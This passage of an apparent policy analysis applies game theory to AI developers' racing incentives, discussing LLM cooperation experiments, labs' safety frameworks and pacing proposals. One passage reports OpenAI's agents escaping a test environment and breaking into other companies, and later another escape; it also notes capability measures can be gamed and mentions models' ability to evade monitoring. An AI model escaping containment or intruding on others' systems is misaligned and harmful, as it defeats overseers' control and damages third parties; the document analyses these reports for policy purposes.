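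Tewolde and colleagues provide a stricter test, because their arrangements change the game. Under their contracts, players make payments that depend on what each player does. In their prisoner's dilemma, T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2, T falls to 1 and S rises to 2, so cooperation becomes dominant. Their mediator plays on behalf of anyone who asks it to, following a plan that everyone can read. For example, it might cooperate if both players hand over their decision and defect if only one does. A player who hands over its decision gets 2 if the other does the same and is never left cooperating alone.

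These two arrangements restored cooperation most effectively among models that had always defected without them. Repeating the game also helped, but much less when the models kept meeting new partners, even though they could see how each partner had behaved before. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of self-interest. This is encouraging for the theory of incentives in the previous section, because a model doesn't need to care about others to keep an agreement that benefits it.

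### Do the payoffs or the words decide?

The same model can rarely cooperate in one experiment and usually choose the safe option in another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the choices. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time. In the AI race at a maximum risk of 10%, it chose the safe option 88% of the time, although the payoffs there give even less reason to be safe than the prisoner's dilemma gives to cooperate. The payoffs therefore can't explain such a large reversal. The words "safe" and "unsafe" are a more likely cause, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

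*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of labels alone. The larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma with choices named Cooperate and Defect. When the researchers changed only the names, to Circle and Square, all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two. Concern for the rival or the public can't explain the change, because each choice had the same consequences as before. Nobody has run the equivalent test on people playing the AI race, where a SAFE button might also attract some players for reasons unrelated to points.

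Models from the same company also differ in how often they cooperate. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57% over a similar period. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to research that Affonso cites, so some of these models cooperate more than people do and others less.

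The last round of Affonso's game is a good test of the theory because the players know that no punishment can follow. Backward induction predicts no cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, which suggests that it had been cooperating to protect its future payoffs. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, whereas people usually cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time. An agreement with a known end date would therefore be much safer with Claude than with Gemini, even though their records before the last round might look similar.

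The matrices best predict the choices of recent models that see only the payoffs and choose once. They are poor at predicting the choices of people in an unfamiliar race and of models reading a realistic description, which are the cases most like a company deciding what to release. The failure that matters most for policy is that participants' behaviour didn't change when the risk rose from 60% to 90%, even though the calculated payoffs then favoured safety for almost anyone who trusted the other player even slightly. A regulator who set a penalty by the same calculation might also find that it had little effect. Companies have more at stake than £2 and can pay people to calculate the payoffs, so they may respond to a penalty more than the participants did to the risk. But if they also respond to what a rival did last, making one company's precautions visible to the others could do more than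 raising the fine further.

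## Which of these games are today's AI developers in?

Whether developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what each would do if it were sure that its rivals would stay safe. In a stag hunt it would stay safe too, because R is above T, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would take advantage of them.

No leading AI company has ever been sure of its rivals' restraint, so nobody has observed the answer directly. The available evidence mostly bears on other comparisons:

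| What a developer does | What that suggests | Games it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to slow down alone | P is above S | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, deadlock |
| Backs binding limits that would apply to itself | R is above P | All except deadlock |
| Slows down while its rivals race | S is above P | Chicken, harmony |
| Keeps to a limit it could secretly break, when sure that its rivals are keeping to theirs | R is above T | Stag hunt, harmony |

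Most of what AI companies said about slowing down in 2026 was that they wouldn't do it alone but would accept a binding limit on everyone. A company with this position could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards those capabilities require. All three have kept some freedom to relax these safeguards if competitors are less careful.

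OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception in 2025, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a danger that a competitor had already created. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, describes the safety of frontier AI as a global public good, and says that the company's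 adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

The reasoning is the same as in the RAND model, where a country that stays careful when its rival is careless gives up its position without making anyone safer. The clauses are therefore good evidence that P is above S, at least for the most expensive safeguards.

These clauses are weaker evidence about T and R. A company in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would relax its safeguards whatever its rivals did, so a clause that lets a company relax them only after a rival does looks more like a stag hunt. But a company in a repeated prisoner's dilemma would write the same clause, because the threat to respond in kind deters its rivals from relaxing their safeguards. A promise to adopt stricter safeguards once competitors had adopted them would be more informative. Anthropic's list of industry-wide recommendations comes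 close, but it doesn't commit the company to anything. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026) expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but that isn't a commitment either.

### The employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement on the automation of AI research. It warns that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

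akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list from July 28, counts 1,134 names, of which 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so this was more than a protest by junior staff.

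Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well, because in both games mutual safety is better than mutual unsafety and being the only safe developer is worse than either. The games differ in what a company would do if the others had already slowed down, which the description leaves out.

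In their personal comments, some of the signatories sound more like players in a stag hunt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge can move players from one equilibrium of a stag hunt to the other, but it doesn't change what they do in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic similarly warned in June, DigiconAsia reports, that restraint between the United States and China could break down if one side feared falling behind. Fear of falling behind is a reason to be unsafe in both games. The temptation to get ahead of rivals who have stopped exists only in the prisoner's dilemma, and the signatories hardly mention it.

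People rarely admit publicly to that kind of temptation, though, and signing doesn't commit anyone to being safe. The Decoder notes that the text asks for the ability to brake rather than a pause, and that the signatories disagree with each other.

### Why calls for restraint reveal so little

In all five sample games in the first section, a developer earns more if its rival is safe, whatever it does itself. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 8, 6, 2 and 0, an unsafe developer that talks its rival into being safe goes from 2 to 8, but would get only 6 if it became safe as well. The developer that intends to cheat therefore gains the most from a successful appeal for restraint. With the stag hunt payoffs of 5, 6, 2 and 0, an unsafe developer that persuades its rival goes from 2 to 5, or to 6 if it also becomes safe. The economist Robert Aumann noticed in 1990 that a version of this problem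 exists even in games like the stag hunt. A player who plans to be unsafe would still like the other to be safe, so a promise to be safe is not evidence that the player will keep it.

Support for binding limits is somewhat more informative, because a developer in deadlock would be worse off under them. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma wants binding limits at least as much as one in a stag hunt, since it has no other way to reach mutual safety. Amodei's call for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) therefore suggests that Anthropic prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would hold back without a law if its rivals did.

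A company's position in the race also affects what it gains from a limit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf grants that competition makes AI more dangerous but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Suppose the RAND payoffs apply (100 for coming first, 20 for coming second and a shared loss of 10) and the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both sides are safe. Rushing can add at most ten percentage points, worth 8, which is less than the loss of 10, so the leader prefers to stay safe if its rival does. A laggard that could raise its chance from 10% to 30% would gain 16, which is more than the loss, so it would prefer to cheat. Even if a leader sincerely wants restraint, that doesn't show that its rivals do. Karpf adds that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. On this reasoning,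 their support is stronger evidence than the leader's that R is above P, though it is still only verbal.

### Restraint that costs something

An action is better evidence when the developer gives something up to take it. The clearest example is OpenAI's decision to stop training while its competitors carried on. In July the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI also says it paused both training and testing of its most capable models in September, after another escape.

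In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, a company whose rivals were racing would never pause, so S must have been above P when OpenAI paused. This was probably because the immediate danger was private. OpenAI's own agents were attacking other firms, and another such incident would have hurt OpenAI first. In the terms of Han and colleagues' model, the setback risk was high enough to make safety worthwhile whatever anyone else did. OpenAI still might not accept a long delay to reduce a danger that it shared with everybody.

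OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing than it seems. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that demand for the company's Astra model had strained its computing capacity so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers. Siddiqui also reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, which suggests he didn't expect OpenAI to hold back alone for long.

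If rivals had kept training during the pause, that wouldn't have shown which game they were in either. OpenAI could resume at any time, and even in a stag hunt, a developer has good reason to keep training if it doubts that the other will keep pausing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei sets out three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since begun working with evaluators. It will take the other two only with others. This division is better evidence than the essay's arguments of where Anthropic thinks restraint stops being worthwhile unless others join. Giving evaluators access slows the company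 only a little, but it could lose its position if it slowed down alone.

### OpenAI's proposal

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

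They favour measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it the week before and published the company's own scores. He concedes that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), so publishing them was a sacrifice, though a small one compared with the prize.

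OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind, which again compares P with S. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies follow the rules, or what would happen to a company that broke them.

An agreement can work without penalties in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so OpenAI may have omitted penalties because it believes the companies are in a stag hunt. It may also have left the hardest clauses for later, as most first drafts do, or want an agreement it could easily leave. Its response when somebody proposes a penalty that would hurt it should help show which explanation is right.

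### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's scores, welcomed the idea of shared measures, and described three drawbacks of basing a limit on perplexity. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details of the reply.

Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the second, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same score on Pachocki's measure, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall capability index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on the index (137 against 149), so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

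The measure is also easy to game. Kaplan argues that a company could change its training so that the score looked worse but the model stayed just as capable, avoiding the limit while giving up almost nothing. A limit on the first stage would also push companies to put more effort into the second, where he thinks the risk of misaligned behaviour may be greater. Anthropic says that flaws in its own training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

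If every company preferred to be safe whenever the others were, none would bother to disguise its progress. Kaplan's objection about gaming could therefore mean that he thinks at least one company has T above R.

But a measure that is easy to fake is also useless in a stag hunt, because it can't reassure anyone. In the earlier example, an inspector who usually caught unsafe work raised a country's confidence in its rival from 50% to 82%, above the 64% needed to make being safe worthwhile. If an unsafe rival could pass as often as a safe one, a good report would leave confidence at 50%, and both countries would stay unsafe even though neither wanted to exploit the other. Both readings are therefore still possible. Kaplan would also replace a weak measure with several, adding overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is a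 constructive answer from a competitor, but a company that wanted to delay any limit could also ask for better measurements first.

The third drawback affects the matrix because a limit lowers the gain from haste only if companies can't get the same gain another way. If reinforcement learning is a close substitute for the first stage of training, a limit on perplexity barely lowers T and may increase the danger.

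### Does safety cost speed or sales?

All the matrices in which a developer does better by rushing assume that precautions put it at a disadvantage. Amodei partly disputes this. In his second essay he describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers and competitors then copy them. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

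Suppose the game starts as the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 8, 6, 2 and 0. If a careful company gains 4 in customers and staff by standing out from a careless one, S rises to 4 and the game becomes chicken. One company can then benefit from being known for safety, but a second would gain less because it would no longer stand out. If the careless company also loses 3 because recruits and customers leave for its rival, T falls to 5 and the game becomes harmony. Amodei's story about recruits fits the second case, because losing recruits is what makes the other companies change.

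The sales figures are compatible with this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $81 billion in late November and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, and rates their best models as equal on his measure. Anthropic's reputation for caution hasn't prevented its commercial success. But Anthropic could be earning more because its products suit paying customers better, and two companies are far too few to distinguish between the explanations.

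Amodei's argument also works best for practices that outsiders can see. Publishing a safety technique or using an outside evaluator can impress job applicants, but six extra months of testing before a model is announced mostly makes the developer look late. Amodei himself calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This implies that safety is not always in a developer's commercial interest.

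Falling behind can also make safety work harder. *The Checklist*, an Anthropic researcher's plan for the years before transformative AI, argues that Anthropic's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. A developer that believes this has safety as well as profit reasons to put a lower value on S, so caring more about safety could make it less willing to slow down alone.

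### Does coming first pay?

OpenAI released ChatGPT four years ago and had almost no competitors at first. By Parekh's figures, its main competitor now earns more and has an equally good model, so being first with a product didn't bring a lasting advantage. Each company is worth more than a trillion dollars, so coming second was also very lucrative.

In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, unsafe development stops being dominant once second place is worth more than half as much as first. Judging by the past four years, second place in AI easily meets that condition. But when a rival is only weeks behind, even a brief pause can lose a company the lead, so a safe developer is less likely to beat an unsafe one. If second place were worth 60 but a safe developer had only a 10% chance of coming first, instead of 30%, the gain from haste would be 16, which exceeds the cost of 10, and unsafe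 development would be dominant again. So the fact that rivals follow within months does not prove that companies can wait without losing much.

The record may also be a poor guide to the next stage. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could grow rather than disappear, and second place would be worth far less than it was with chatbots. This is the best argument that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company's lead would grow fastest if all its rivals had stopped. But faster progress also makes a loss of control more likely, which increases the expected harm to everyone. Whether automated research pushes the companies towards a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whether it adds more to the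 advantage of leading or to that shared harm, and nobody has measured either.

### Whose payoffs?

Employees, companies and governments have different payoffs. In Papenhausen's matrix, winning is worth 10 and the chance of doom is 20%. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a company that acts only for them might count doom as −10. Building alone then yields 6 and mutual pausing 0, which puts the company in a prisoner's dilemma. An employee who agrees with the company about the technology and the odds but counts doom as −90 is in a stag hunt, because building alone then yields −10. An employee's signature is therefore better evidence of the employee's payoffs than of the company's, unless the signatory runs the company, as Amodei does.

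Governments have their own payoffs. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, so even a slowdown that everyone joined could be very expensive for the United States. It also reports that American companies and officials fear handing the lead to China. Altman and Brockman write that they look at AI through commercial, national and human "lenses", which amounts to three payoff matrices with different entries.

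What counts as "safe" matters just as much. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. If "safe" means a halt, he prefers mutual development to mutual restraint, as in deadlock, but he prefers mutual restraint if "safe" means a slower pace with time for safety work.

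The lack of an agreement between the companies doesn't settle which game they are in either, because the law may be discouraging one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the threat of antitrust action may deter companies from working together on safety even when doing so would clearly be beneficial, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support. In the RAND stag hunt with a shared cost of 25, T is 51 and R is 60. If an agreement to be safe exposed each side to an expected legal cost of 10, R would fall to 50, below T, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government could reverse that change by exempting such agreements from antitrust law, without punishing anyone for being unsafe.

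### The case for each reading

Developers may be in a prisoner's dilemma because a company could gain by continuing even if it were certain its rivals had stopped. It could use automated research to build a lead they might never close, and could hide much of the work inside its own data centres. No company has offered to pay a penalty large enough to remove the temptation to do this. Developers could be in this dilemma even if they are all honest about the danger, because a company can fear a catastrophe and still judge that the prize is worth the added risk.

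The size of the shared loss supports the view that AI developers are in a stag hunt. The people running these companies describe risks that would ruin the winner too, and they have asked for what a stag hunt needs: common measures, outside evaluators and a clear view of what rivals are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given competitors information they would normally keep secret. If the leaders' estimates of the danger are sincere, many of them would probably expect to lose more than they gained by cheating on a verified agreement.

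The view that no single matrix fits has the most support, because the companies behave differently depending on the precaution. OpenAI stopped training when its own agents were out of control, and Anthropic gave evaluators access without waiting for other companies, so for some precautions safety was the better choice whatever rivals did. Neither has unilaterally accepted a lasting limit on its progress. For that decision, American companies could well be in a stag hunt with each other and a prisoner's dilemma with China. A company that trusts every domestic rival may then still race because it expects a foreign one to.

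If evaluators worked inside every leading company and reported their findings to the others, we could see how T compares with R. A company would be behaving like a stag hunter if it stayed well below an agreed limit while its rivals did the same, but not if it kept finding ways to improve its models that the agreed measure didn't capture.
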